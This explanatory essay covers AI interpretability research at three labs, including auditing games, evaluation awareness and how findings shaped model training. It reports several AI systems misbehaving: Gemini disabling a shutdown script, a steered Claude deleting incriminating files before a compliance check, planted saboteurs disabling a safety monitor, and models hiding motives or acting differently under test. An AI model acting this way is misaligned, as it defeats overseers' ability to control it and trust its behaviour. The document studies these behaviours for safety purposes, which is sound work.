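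Each project needs a "North Star", a long-term goal that matters for safety, and a "proxy task", a test that researchers can run today. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when they think someone is testing them, a suitable proxy task is to find a current model that does this and try to suppress that behavior.

The team's main example of success came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared well behaved in Anthropic's alignment tests, largely because it could tell it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction found by comparing just two prompts, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple method, despite years of work on them.

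A badly chosen proxy task can mislead researchers. A lie detector might do well on a test by catching only models that write "I should lie now", but miss models that lie more carefully. The team therefore advises researchers to keep asking how a method could pass the test without achieving the real goal.

It also recommends trying the easiest methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model at all. In one of the team's own investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its chain of thought and found confusion about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they told it clearly that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. This explained the behaviour, so they didn't go on to more sophisticated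 methods.

Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but the team suggests checking after about two weeks whether the work has led to anything testable. A prediction such as "Based on my hypothesis, I predict intervention X will have effect Y" is enough. If researchers can't find a test after a real effort, the team thinks they should usually try something else.

The team used to study models' internals in order to understand the models. Its work can now involve either internals or understanding, so it includes using probes that nobody tries to interpret and reading a model's chain of thought. The team says this is broader than mechanistic interpretability and that it doesn't much mind what the work is called.

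The team addressed the statement to interpretability researchers in companies and universities who share its concern about AGI and want their work to pay off within about ten years. People who expect AGI to take much longer, or to look nothing like today's models, have less reason to follow its advice. The team thinks attempts to reverse-engineer models completely should continue as one bet among several, but that an additional researcher would probably do more good on a practical problem.

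### Why release more SAEs?

Less than three weeks later, the team released *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a new collection of the tools it had supposedly abandoned. Google DeepMind believed it was the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI company. Producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters in total, about 37 times as many as in the largest model the tools are for.

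The collection has SAEs and transcoders for every layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 in all five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Anyone can download them and look for the features behind a jailbreak, for example, without having to train an SAE first.

Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that the team had deprioritised fundamental research on SAEs but still hoped that these would be useful to other researchers. This is consistent with what the team said in March, because training a large set of SAEs for others to use can be done with known methods and does not require inventing better ones. The team had also found SAEs to be good for discovery, which is probably what most outsiders would use them for.

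Some of the March research went into Gemma Scope 2. Smith and colleagues had added a training penalty to prevent features that are active on a large share of text, which are often hard to interpret. Gemma Scope 2 uses a penalty with the same purpose. It also includes versions trained for chat models, which addresses a weakness of the first release that the harmful-intent experiment had revealed.

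### The work in 2026

The team's informal research updates after December were mostly about behaviour and training. In one, the team built very simple AI agents that reliably find interesting differences in how two models behave. In another, it found that most of the safety-relevant properties it examined in Gemini seem to come from supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. It then looked at filtering those examples, which doesn't require understanding the model's circuits.

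Other work looks more like traditional interpretability. DiffusionGemma, a recent Google DeepMind model, produces its final text over many steps, passing lists of numbers as well as words from one step to the next. If people can't interpret those numbers, the model could do a lot of reasoning that nobody can monitor. Researchers working with Nanda have studied this problem. They have also written 3,356 test questions for tools that translate activations into text, which in 2024 might have been judged only by a reconstruction score.

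### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's sparse models, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares full understanding to using a proper debugger, and practical methods to adding print statements to a program, which reveal a little at a time and can mislead. Gao also argues that full understanding would be more likely to keep working on future models, because researchers who know why a safety method works can tell when it is about to fail.

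Gao disputes that ambitious research lacks good feedback. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones predicted from their explanation and see whether the model still performs well. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest of these tests. Gao takes this as a sign that much progress is left to measure, but it also shows how far away full understanding is.

Researchers have made some progress. In 2022, they needed more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, to explain one simple behaviour in a language model. OpenAI's sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao admits that the comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI built those models to be easy to interpret.

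Someone replying to Gao doubted that full understanding is possible even in principle, because AI models absorb much of the world's detail and no person could hold it all in mind. If researchers settle for good approximations, the commenter argued, it is hard to see how their work differs from pragmatic interpretability. Another commenter defended Gao, arguing that companies will be tempted to train models against whatever their interpretability tools detect. This could teach models to hide their thoughts from simple tools, and a deeper understanding might be harder to evade.

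The Google DeepMind interpretability team also faced the objection that breakthroughs can't be planned. Newton and Darwin could hardly have explained in advance how their theories would change the world, and a rule to drop a line of research after two weeks might have stopped them. Rohin Shah answered that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. The team accepts that it may miss some breakthroughs with its approach, and its members disagree about how much open-ended research to do.

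Much of the dispute is about time. Gao hopes that an interpretable model as capable as GPT-1 would teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2, and so on. The Google DeepMind team gives substantial weight to AGI arriving within two to five years of its statement, which would leave little time for that many steps. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, another reply from that December, argues that both camps are right about something important and that both miss something. It seems sensible for the field to pursue both approaches, and Google DeepMind had less reason to pursue the ambitious one because OpenAI was doing so.

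### The team's standing after the change

The team denies that it changed course to prove its usefulness to Google, and says it has a lot of autonomy to pursue long-term impact. This is weak evidence on its own, because a team under pressure might say the same. But the team also gave detailed technical reasons, and researchers outside the big companies, who had no stake in Google's opinion, had been making similar arguments. Google DeepMind's early-2025 advertisement for applied interpretability also said that Conmy, Nanda and Shah would choose projects for their value to AGI safety "rather than e.g. commercial incentives".

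The change probably improved the team's position with Shah, the manager it reports to. In its December statement the team thanks him for "being right about many of these points well before we were", so it had moved towards his view. The change also made the team's value easier to explain to people outside safety research, since a probe that catches misuse in Gemini needs less justification than a lower reconstruction error.

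The company seems to have been willing to support the team. Gemma Scope 2 needed a lot of storage and computing power, and the researchers could study records of Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning, which few companies would show to outsiders. However, the team had released the first Gemma Scope before it changed direction, so it was already getting substantial resources. Nothing public shows whether its budget or its share of Google DeepMind's chips rose afterwards.

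There is little evidence that mechanistic interpretability lost standing at Google DeepMind. In early 2025, *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring* gave it as one of only two examples of the safety team's alignment work. The July 2026 summary lists it as one of seven areas, but that list is more detailed.

The team's standing probably rose a little. Its tools became more useful to the rest of the company and its manager agreed with its new direction, but the number of people signing its main posts barely changed in 2025.

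## What did Anthropic say interpretability would achieve by 2027, and how close is it?

In April 2025, Amodei set the goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Published tests suggest Anthropic is still a long way from it. In a 2026 experiment, an AI auditor with a new tool for reading a model's internals identified a planted motive in only 12% to 15% of attempts. Anthropic doesn't appear to have repeated or withdrawn the goal, and its latest safety plans include no target for how many problems interpretability should detect.

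### The goal and the longer forecast

Amodei didn't define the goal. In the sentence announcing it, he also wrote that Anthropic was "doubling down on interpretability", but he didn't say whether that meant more people, more chips or both. He urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to allocate more resources too, warning that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage, especially in industries that value explanations.

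He made a separate forecast for an "MRI for AI", a dependable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models. He would bet strongly that interpretability will reach that point within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. The scan would show whether a model tends to lie or seek power, where it is vulnerable to jailbreaks, and what it is good and bad at. Developers would then retrain the model and scan it again to check whether the problems were fixed.

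The 2027 goal is easier than the full scan, because a tool could detect most problems in ordinary models before it could diagnose very advanced ones. But Amodei also thought that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, three to nine years before the full scan would be ready. He hoped that export controls on chips would give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend on interpretability. By his own figures, that lead is too short to close the gap, so a good deal depends on the 2027 goal.

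### What would count as success?

Amodei's list for the scan is the best guide to which problems count, but it ranges from flaws in the model's aims, such as a tendency to deceive, to weaknesses that other people exploit, such as vulnerability to jailbreaks. If minor faults such as answering in the wrong language also count, the goal becomes much easier to reach.

It is also unclear what total "most" refers to. Nobody has a complete list of any model's problems, so researchers can only measure how many deliberately planted problems they find. A plain count could also mislead, because an auditor who found nine odd habits but missed one plan for sabotage would have detected 90% of the problems.

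"By 2027" strictly means before the year begins, which was less than four weeks away on 5 December 2026. If Amodei meant the end of 2027, Anthropic had almost 13 months left.

"Reliably" involves two error rates, one for missed flaws and one for false alarms. Suppose a tool detects 80% of planted flaws and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound models. If a fraction *p* of all models are flawed, the chance that an alarm is correct is

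0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*))

The table shows what would happen with 10,000 models.

| Flawed models | Flaws detected | Flaws missed | False alarms | Alarms that are correct | Cleared models that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (50%) | 4,000 | 1,000 | 250 | 94% | 17% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 800 | 200 | 450 | 64% | 2.3% |
| 100 (1%) | 80 | 20 | 495 | 14% | 0.2% |

When half the models are flawed, a company can trust the tool's alarms but not its clean results. When 1% are flawed, about six in seven alarms are false, and engineers who keep chasing them may start to ignore the tool. A clean result is then very reassuring, mostly because flaws were rare to begin with, and it lowers the risk of a flaw from 1% to 0.2%.

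The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of checks. If a company checks a sound model for 20 separate problems, with a 5% false-alarm rate on each and independent errors, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). Alarms can still be useful if they're easy to investigate. But showing that a tool is reliable requires both its detection rate and its false-alarm rate, and Anthropic's experiments have mostly measured detection.

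### The auditing game

Amodei's optimism came partly from a game in which teams investigated a deliberately flawed version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which reused the model, describes how it was trained. Companies often train a model using a reward model, a second AI system that scores its answers. Anthropic's researchers wrote documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. They trained Claude on these documents, then taught it to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

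An auditor who notices the chocolate has found only a symptom. To win, the auditor has to discover that the model does these things because it believes reward models favour them.

Four human teams played the auditing game, according to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025). Amodei reported that several won, some with the help of interpretability tools. This was encouraging, but four attempts on one model can't establish a detection rate.

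People also can't play again once they know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents that could. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, reports that a single agent won 13% of the time under realistic conditions and tended to fixate on its first idea. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the win rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to winning. The researchers had developed the agent on the same game they tested it on, so these rates may overstate its ability.

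Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out a more serious weakness. The earlier agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the flawed model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented study. The SAE may therefore have been mainly a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. Such a search is useful if a flaw comes from documents the company can find, but not if the relevant data is extremely rare or no particular data caused the problem.

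### Audits with and without internal tools

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of flaws. It consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring one country. The researchers also used two methods to train the models not to confess. Models trained with the stronger method admitted to their behaviour on only 1% to 2% of test prompts.

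An AI agent then audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could submit up to ten guesses and passed if any was right, which is generous. With ordinary conversation it passed about 37% of the time. The two best tools raised this to more than 50%, and neither involved looking inside the model.

One of these tools gets the model to write the user's side of a conversation. It worked well on a model that gave gushing feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Some of the user messages this model wrote introduced the user as an Anthropic researcher. The agent sent those messages back to the model, saw the change in tone and identified the behaviour.

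Tools that use a model's internals had mixed results, and helped mainly with the easier models. The best were "activation oracles", models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In one group of models, they beat plain conversation on eight of the 14 behaviours, and raised the pass rate for opposition to AI regulation from 0% to 88%. SAEs helped less often, but on another model that opposed AI regulation, the features most active on 50 ordinary prompts included several about AI governance and safety policy. Internal tools are meant to find behaviours like this one, which conversation alone had never exposed.

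Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could reveal good evidence and still not help the auditing agent. Agents often used a tool only five or ten times before going back to conversation. They also followed false leads, or saw the right evidence without realising what it meant. Anthropic therefore needs better auditors as well as better tools to meet the 2027 goal.

Models that had learned the planted behaviour from documents were also much easier to audit than models that had learned it from example conversations. A company could therefore reach "most" just by testing itself on models trained on documents.

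In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a shortened version of the audit Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. One saboteur, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, stopped the crashes by disabling the monitor's ability to detect anything.

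An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. Bowman, who does a similar job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to study the results. He classified all five models correctly. The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because the evidence against the other two was hard to spot among thousands of conversations. Bowman found it by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

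Behavioural testing was enough here, but the saboteurs had not been trained to hide from an audit. The sample was also only three saboteurs and two harmless models. An audit that catches 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three about 5% of the time (0.37³), and two harmless models are very little evidence about the rate of false alarms.

### Turning activations into sentences

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which translate activations into ordinary sentences. An NLA uses two extra copies of the model under study:

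1. The researchers take an activation, *h*, from the original model.
2. One copy, the verbaliser, writes a description of it, *z*.
3. The other copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the original numbers, giving *R*(*z*).

Training makes the average error as small as possible:

error = mean ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

An SAE is limited to a fixed dictionary of features that somebody must then interpret, but an NLA can write anything.

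That freedom is also a risk, since the two copies could develop a code that no person could read. To discourage this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained them on summaries of texts. The researchers later paraphrased the descriptions and translated them into French. The reconstructor did almost as well with these versions, so it was probably relying on the descriptions' ordinary meaning. The descriptions accounted for only 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

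The paper lists all its authors, including Dan Mossing, under Anthropic. He had therefore probably left OpenAI by May 2026, which would mean OpenAI's interpretability team has needed a new leader.

The researchers tested NLAs on the flawed Haiku from the auditing game. They trained the NLA on generic text and gave the auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, no access to the data that had created the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the auditor won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got Haiku to put chocolate in a recipe, then found descriptions of Haiku's activations that mentioned known reward-model biases.

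This is at least a fourfold improvement on a harder version of the game, but it depended on knowledge that nobody would have in advance in a real audit. Earlier research had shown which layer of the model contained the idea of reward-model bias, and the researchers trained the NLA on that layer. The output of an NLA trained on a later layer never mentioned the bias.

Repeated attempts should help, since ten independent attempts with a 12% chance each would include at least one win about 72% of the time (1 − 0.88¹⁰). But most of the ten reports would be wrong, and the company would have to work out which one to believe.

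NLAs have also helped with problems that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as really a Russian speaker, often before the text gave any plausible clue. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples. Staff had noticed the strange replies before the NLA helped to diagnose them.

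Claude's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested is a better example of detection. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, NLA descriptions suggested that it had this suspicion in 16% of conversations, although it never said so. The figure was 26% on a well-known set of coding problems and under 1% in real conversations on Claude's website. Tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that such suspicion can make a model look better behaved than it is.

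The percentages are imprecise measurements of what Claude believes. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the conversation if any of the 50 descriptions showed awareness of a test. In a test where Claude could blackmail an engineer, this method found less suspicion than Claude had openly expressed, apparently because the sample often missed the relevant passage. The comparisons are more convincing. Measured suspicion fell or stayed the same when the researchers rewrote tests to be more realistic.

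NLAs also produce false claims. One description quoted a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. The researchers can catch such errors by checking the text, but they can't check claims about the model's internal reasoning this way. They trust broad themes more than details, and give more weight to claims that recur across several tokens.

The compute required is another obstacle. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so the researchers consider it impractical to cover every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens. They also can't use it to monitor a whole training run.

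### Words the model hasn't said

Two months later, Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced a different way to read a model's internal representations. Its method, the Jacobian lens, lists words the model is disposed to output, whether or not it does.

The researchers measured how a small change to the activations at one layer would affect the model's final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 texts:

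*J* = mean(∂*h*_final / ∂*h*_layer)

The averaging removes what is specific to one text and leaves the model's general tendencies. Multiplying an activation by *J* and then applying the usual last step gives every word in the model's vocabulary a score, and the highest-scoring words are the reading.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this to the small part of brain activity that people can describe and control. The comparison has some experimental support. When researchers suppressed these representations, Claude could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

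The researchers then tried the lens on safety problems. During some tests, the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readings, and removing the representations behind them could bring out malicious behaviour the model had not shown before. The lens also picked up "reward" and "bias" in the flawed model from the auditing game, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code.

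*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* provides good evidence that a model's bad intentions can leave readable traces, but weaker evidence that an auditor would catch them, since the researchers already knew what was wrong with both models. The word "trick" would presumably also appear in the lens's output when a sound model reads a detective story. The lens covers only concepts the model can express in a single token, and most of the model's features lie outside the workspace.

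### Has Anthropic kept the goal?

Anthropic will almost certainly miss the goal if "by 2027" means by the start of that year. Nobody has published a test in which interpretability tools reliably find most flaws, even planted ones. Whether Anthropic will meet the goal by the end of 2027 is harder to predict. One new tool raised the win rate from under 3% to 15%, the next could raise it again, and AI auditors are getting better. But an auditor would have to do well on many kinds of flaw without raising too many false alarms, and Anthropic has barely begun to measure false alarms.

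Anthropic's later plans are more cautious than Amodei's sentence. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version of its voluntary safety policy that took effect in February, the company plans alignment assessments "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability". It ties these assessments to the point when AI can automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams. Using interpretability in an assessment is much easier than using it to detect most problems.

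The policy also requires a public roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as targets for grading its progress rather than hard commitments. In the May 2026 version, Anthropic set a deadline of 1 October for several alignment measures, including adding interpretability findings to its assessments and checking its methods on intentionally misaligned models.

On 19 October, Anthropic retired that goal "in its current form" while it considered which alignment goals would be most effective. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and featured in all its recent system cards. But it admitted that it had tested its alignment arguments on misaligned models less extensively than it had intended. That shortfall matters for the 2027 goal, because the only practical way to measure a detection rate is to plant flaws in models and look for them.

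In its roadmap, Anthropic says AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and that it expects to be carrying out systematic alignment audits consistently by then. This is again a promise about what the company will do, with no figure for what it will find. Anthropic also says its interpretability team aims to identify problems that are hard to see from outside, but it sets no deadline and doesn't say the team will find "most" of them.

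Amodei's website lists one new essay from 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, reports that Amodei now expects AI as capable as all humans within two years. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* describes him as confident that "model neuroscience", meaning mechanistic interpretability, can help manage the danger. Amodei evidently still believes in the research, but neither account mentions the 2027 goal, so it's unclear whether he still expects to meet it.

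### Could interpretability catch a deceptive model?

Amodei's main argument for interpretability is that a model's behaviour is poor evidence of its honesty. He wrote that testing a model for deception by talking to it is a bit like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. It might be much harder for a model to disguise its own computations than to lie well.

Nanda, at Google DeepMind, used to find this argument convincing. Soon after Amodei's essay came out, Nanda objected that the argument sets a standard for behavioural tests that interpretability can't meet either. He doubts that any current research will produce highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, by which he means roughly a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

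The hardest problem Nanda raises is showing that a model is not deceptive. Finding signs of deception is informative, but researchers who find none may have missed them. Nobody knows whether they would need to understand 90% of the model or 99.99% to rule deception out. Their tools have errors, and models seem to contain a long tail of messy, half-learned rules alongside the parts researchers can explain. A capable enough model might also learn to compute in ways the tools can't read.

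Nanda still wants companies to invest in interpretability, as one imperfect safeguard among several. If behavioural tests miss 20% of deceptive models, an internal tool misses 70%, and their failures are independent, only 14% of the models get past both (0.2 × 0.7). Even a weak tool would then catch 30% of the deceptive models that the tests miss. It adds nothing if it catches only models that the tests would have caught anyway, but the jump from 0% to 88% in *AuditBench* suggests that internal tools sometimes find different problems.

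Amodei and Nanda disagree less than they seem to, because a tool could detect most problems in the models of 2027 and still be far from 99.9% reliable against a superintelligence. Nanda also makes an exception for a future in which huge numbers of AI systems do interpretability research, because he doesn't feel able to predict what they would discover.

NLAs partly support both sides. Researchers have used them to find possible explanations, which they then confirmed by other means, and this is one of the uses Nanda recommended. But the verbaliser is a copy of the model under suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it may report honestly even when the original model wouldn't, because its training rewards complete descriptions. They are less sure about information that a model can't put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden backdoor. The auditing game doesn't show whether the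 verbaliser would report honestly, because the flawed Haiku had learned to hide its motive in conversation, not from an NLA.

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) attacks the research more broadly. It argues that AI models are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following each molecule. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, and if a paragraph could explain its behaviour, the model could probably have been far smaller. Any explanation short enough for a person to understand will leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

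The article also describes a long record of disappointment. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a model's decision, barely changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random values. Google DeepMind researchers spent months on one circuit in a model with 70 billion weights, but their explanation worked less well when they slightly changed the task's format. The article concludes that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and recommends studying broad patterns of activity instead of individual neurons and circuits.

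That verdict on the returns now looks too harsh. Since the article appeared, NLAs have helped trace a real fault in Claude to its training data and uncovered suspicions that Claude had not stated. Finding a problem also doesn't require a full explanation of the model. A doctor can find a tumour without understanding every cell, and AI Frontiers points out that a real MRI scan doesn't trace thoughts neuron by neuron.

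The advice to work from broad patterns has held up better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the verbaliser a non-mechanistic method, because it describes an activation without showing how the model produced or used it. Anthropic's progress towards the 2027 goal has therefore come partly from methods that don't explain the model's computation step by step. The objection about unusual cases still applies, because NLAs capture broad themes better than details and may miss a dangerous flaw that appears only in rare circumstances.

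## Do the teams' findings affect how models are trained and released?

They sometimes do, most clearly at Anthropic. In November 2025 the company reported that it had changed its training for Claude Opus 4.5, partly because researchers had looked inside an earlier model and found that it behaved better when it recognised a test. Google DeepMind runs probes in Gemini to detect misuse. OpenAI has published important interpretability research, but there is no clear public case of that research changing one of its models. There is also no public case of an interpretability finding delaying a release at any of the three companies.

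Influence on decisions is the best public evidence of a team's standing, especially when acting on a finding is expensive. A research paper takes little beyond the researchers' time and chips. A result in a system card has at least reached the people preparing a release. A tool in production needs engineers to maintain it and may block paying customers, and delaying or retraining a model can cost even more.

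| Level | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A result published separately | Circuit tracing, natural language autoencoders | Comparison of probes with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) | Toxic persona, sparse models |
| A result reported at release | System cards from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards | None found | None found |
| A tool running in production | Unclear for customer traffic; feature monitoring during part of Claude Opus 4.6's training | Misuse probes in Gemini | None found |
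| A finding that delayed or changed a model | Training changes for Claude Opus 4.5, partly because of internal evidence | None found | None found |

A company can act on internal evidence without telling anyone, so the gaps in this table are weaker evidence than the entries.

### Was Claude Sonnet 4.5 well behaved, or did it recognise the tests?

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic tested it on 100 "honeypots", invented scenarios in which an AI agent could do something seriously wrong, apparently without being caught. The model did nothing wrong in any of them. But more than 80% of the time it also wrote that the situation looked like a test, so it might have behaved well only because it detected a test.

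Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes how researchers trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. The features that had risen most on the honeypots and similar tests included ones for fake or suspicious content and for machine-generated text. The features barely changed on ordinary documents. During training, the model had apparently become more inclined to treat the test scenarios as fake.

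The researchers then used steering to weaken that recognition. One way to find a suitable direction was to compare the model's activations at the end of two sentences:

*v* = *x*("The following is a fictional scenario.") − *x*("The following is a real scenario.")

Subtracting a multiple of *v* at every token should make a scenario seem more real to the model. The researchers made four such directions from pairs of prompts, took ten more from SAE features, and repeated the honeypot tests using these directions.

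All these directions made the model mention tests less often. Most led to misbehaviour in 0% to 5% of the honeypots, and the most effective in 8% or 9%. In one scenario, Claude plays an assistant that has been leaking its company's techniques to students. It learns that a compliance check is coming and that it can delete the incriminating files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Claude normally refused, but with steering it finished its routine work and then deleted the files.

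The researchers also steered with ten random features to check whether steering was just confusing the model. None produced misbehaviour, which makes confusion a less likely explanation. It is still possible, because the steered model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, and Anthropic thought the steering might have damaged its reasoning somewhat.

The 8% to 9% figure comes from the most effective of 14 directions. With only 100 scenarios, a result of 8% is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 15%. The figure also isn't an estimate of how often Claude misbehaves in ordinary use, because researchers design honeypots to be tempting.

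The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots without any steering, so recognising the test could account for most of Sonnet 4.5's improvement on them. But in scenarios where the model could sabotage research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time, while Sonnet 4.5 did so in at most a few of 50 scenarios even when steered. Steering produced no misbehaviour on a test involving financial crimes. Sonnet 4.5 was probably a real improvement, though a smaller one than its perfect score on the honeypots implied.

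Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, judging it very likely to be one of the most trustworthy systems anyone had released. The study belongs at the second level because there is no sign that it delayed or changed the model. It did give readers a reason to doubt a perfect score that Anthropic could have advertised without qualification. Anthropic also recommended making audits of a model's internals a standard part of pre-release testing.

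### How Anthropic changed its tests and training

The next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also recognised when it was being tested, including in scenarios about blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. Anthropic declined to publish the full results for these scenarios because, according to the system card quoted by Willison, it didn't trust them to show what the model would do in a real situation.

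Anthropic then removed parts of the training process that it suspected of making models more alert to tests, according to its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on scenarios very similar to the honeypots, but Opus 4.5 was not trained on any such scenarios. Anthropic sensibly avoided directly training the model to stop noticing or mentioning tests, because a model trained not to mention them might still notice them.

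This is the clearest public case at any of the three companies of evidence from a model's internals helping to change a model. Interpretability doesn't deserve all the credit, because Sonnet 4.5 had expressed its suspicions in plain English, which Anthropic could notice without an SAE. The steering experiments added evidence that the suspicions affected the model's behaviour and were worth addressing. Anthropic cites both kinds of evidence as background to the change, and outsiders can't tell whether the model's remarks alone would have been enough.

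The change only partly worked. An early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5, but the final version mentioned them about as often. When researchers repeated the steering experiments, misbehaviour rose only slightly, in a few settings, and steering in random directions sometimes had similar effects. Anthropic concluded that test awareness had a noticeably weaker influence on Opus 4.5. The comparison with Sonnet 4.5 is loose because the researchers had changed some of the tests and directions.

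### What internal evidence did in later system cards

By February 2026, Anthropic's researchers were also using internal tools to investigate individual faults. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test in which a software tool returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem. The correct answer was 491, and Claude reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers wondered whether Claude was lying.

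The researchers traced the circuit and found a more innocent explanation. Claude had worked out 491 while reading the question, and that result overrode the tool's answer. The deception features became active only after Claude had written the number, apparently because it then recognised its report as misleading. Looking at the features alone could easily have misled the researchers.

Another investigation pointed to a fault in the training data. Claude kept calculating that the area of a triangle was 24 and then writing 48, at one point suggesting that a demon had possessed it. Training had rewarded 48 because the answer key was wrong. The researchers traced Claude's answer to a feature for saying "48" that was already active while Claude read the problem, which suggests that it had memorised the wrong answer. Engineers can use this kind of diagnosis to find data that needs correcting, but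 it reaches the fourth level only if they act on it.

Anthropic also monitored features associated with deception, distress and test awareness on a fraction of the transcripts from Opus 4.6's later training. Another Claude model filtered the transcripts flagged by these features. This comes close to the third level because the tool was used in making a commercial model, but it wasn't used to monitor customers' conversations.

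Evidence from inside the models was becoming more valuable because their written output was becoming a less reliable guide to what they had recognised. The UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11% for Opus 4.5. But when the institute asked the models whether a single interaction was an evaluation, Opus 4.6 correctly recognised evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5.

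Apollo Research also tested an early version of Opus 4.6, but declined to give a formal assessment because the model so often said it thought it was being tested. Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Anthropic thought its own testing could still reveal important problems, citing its interpretability tools, better tests and observations of the model in real use. Interpretability therefore helped support the judgement that the model was safe enough to release.

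In a blackmail test of Opus 4.6, steering nearly eliminated the model's mentions of being tested. But when researchers translated its activations into text, they still found signs of unspoken awareness fairly often. If the same was true of Sonnet 4.5, steering did not fully remove its awareness that the honeypots were tests, and the measured rate of 8% to 9% could understate how often it misbehaves.

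Anthropic measured this unspoken awareness of possibly being tested in Claude Mythos Preview across its main set of behavioural tests, and found it in about 29% of the transcripts, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a page of notes on the model. A companion page, *White-Box Interpretability*, lists some of the features researchers found, including "avoiding suspicion" and "strategic manipulation".

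In its summary of the alignment assessment in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. A model that knowingly crosses a boundary may need different training from one that doesn't recognise it.

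The agency Digital Applied (2026) reports in its guide to the card that the model showed hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes on coding tasks where models are prone to game the grading. This awareness was almost always visible only with interpretability tools. It affected how the model presented its work, for example by making it hedge more, but did not affect the code itself.

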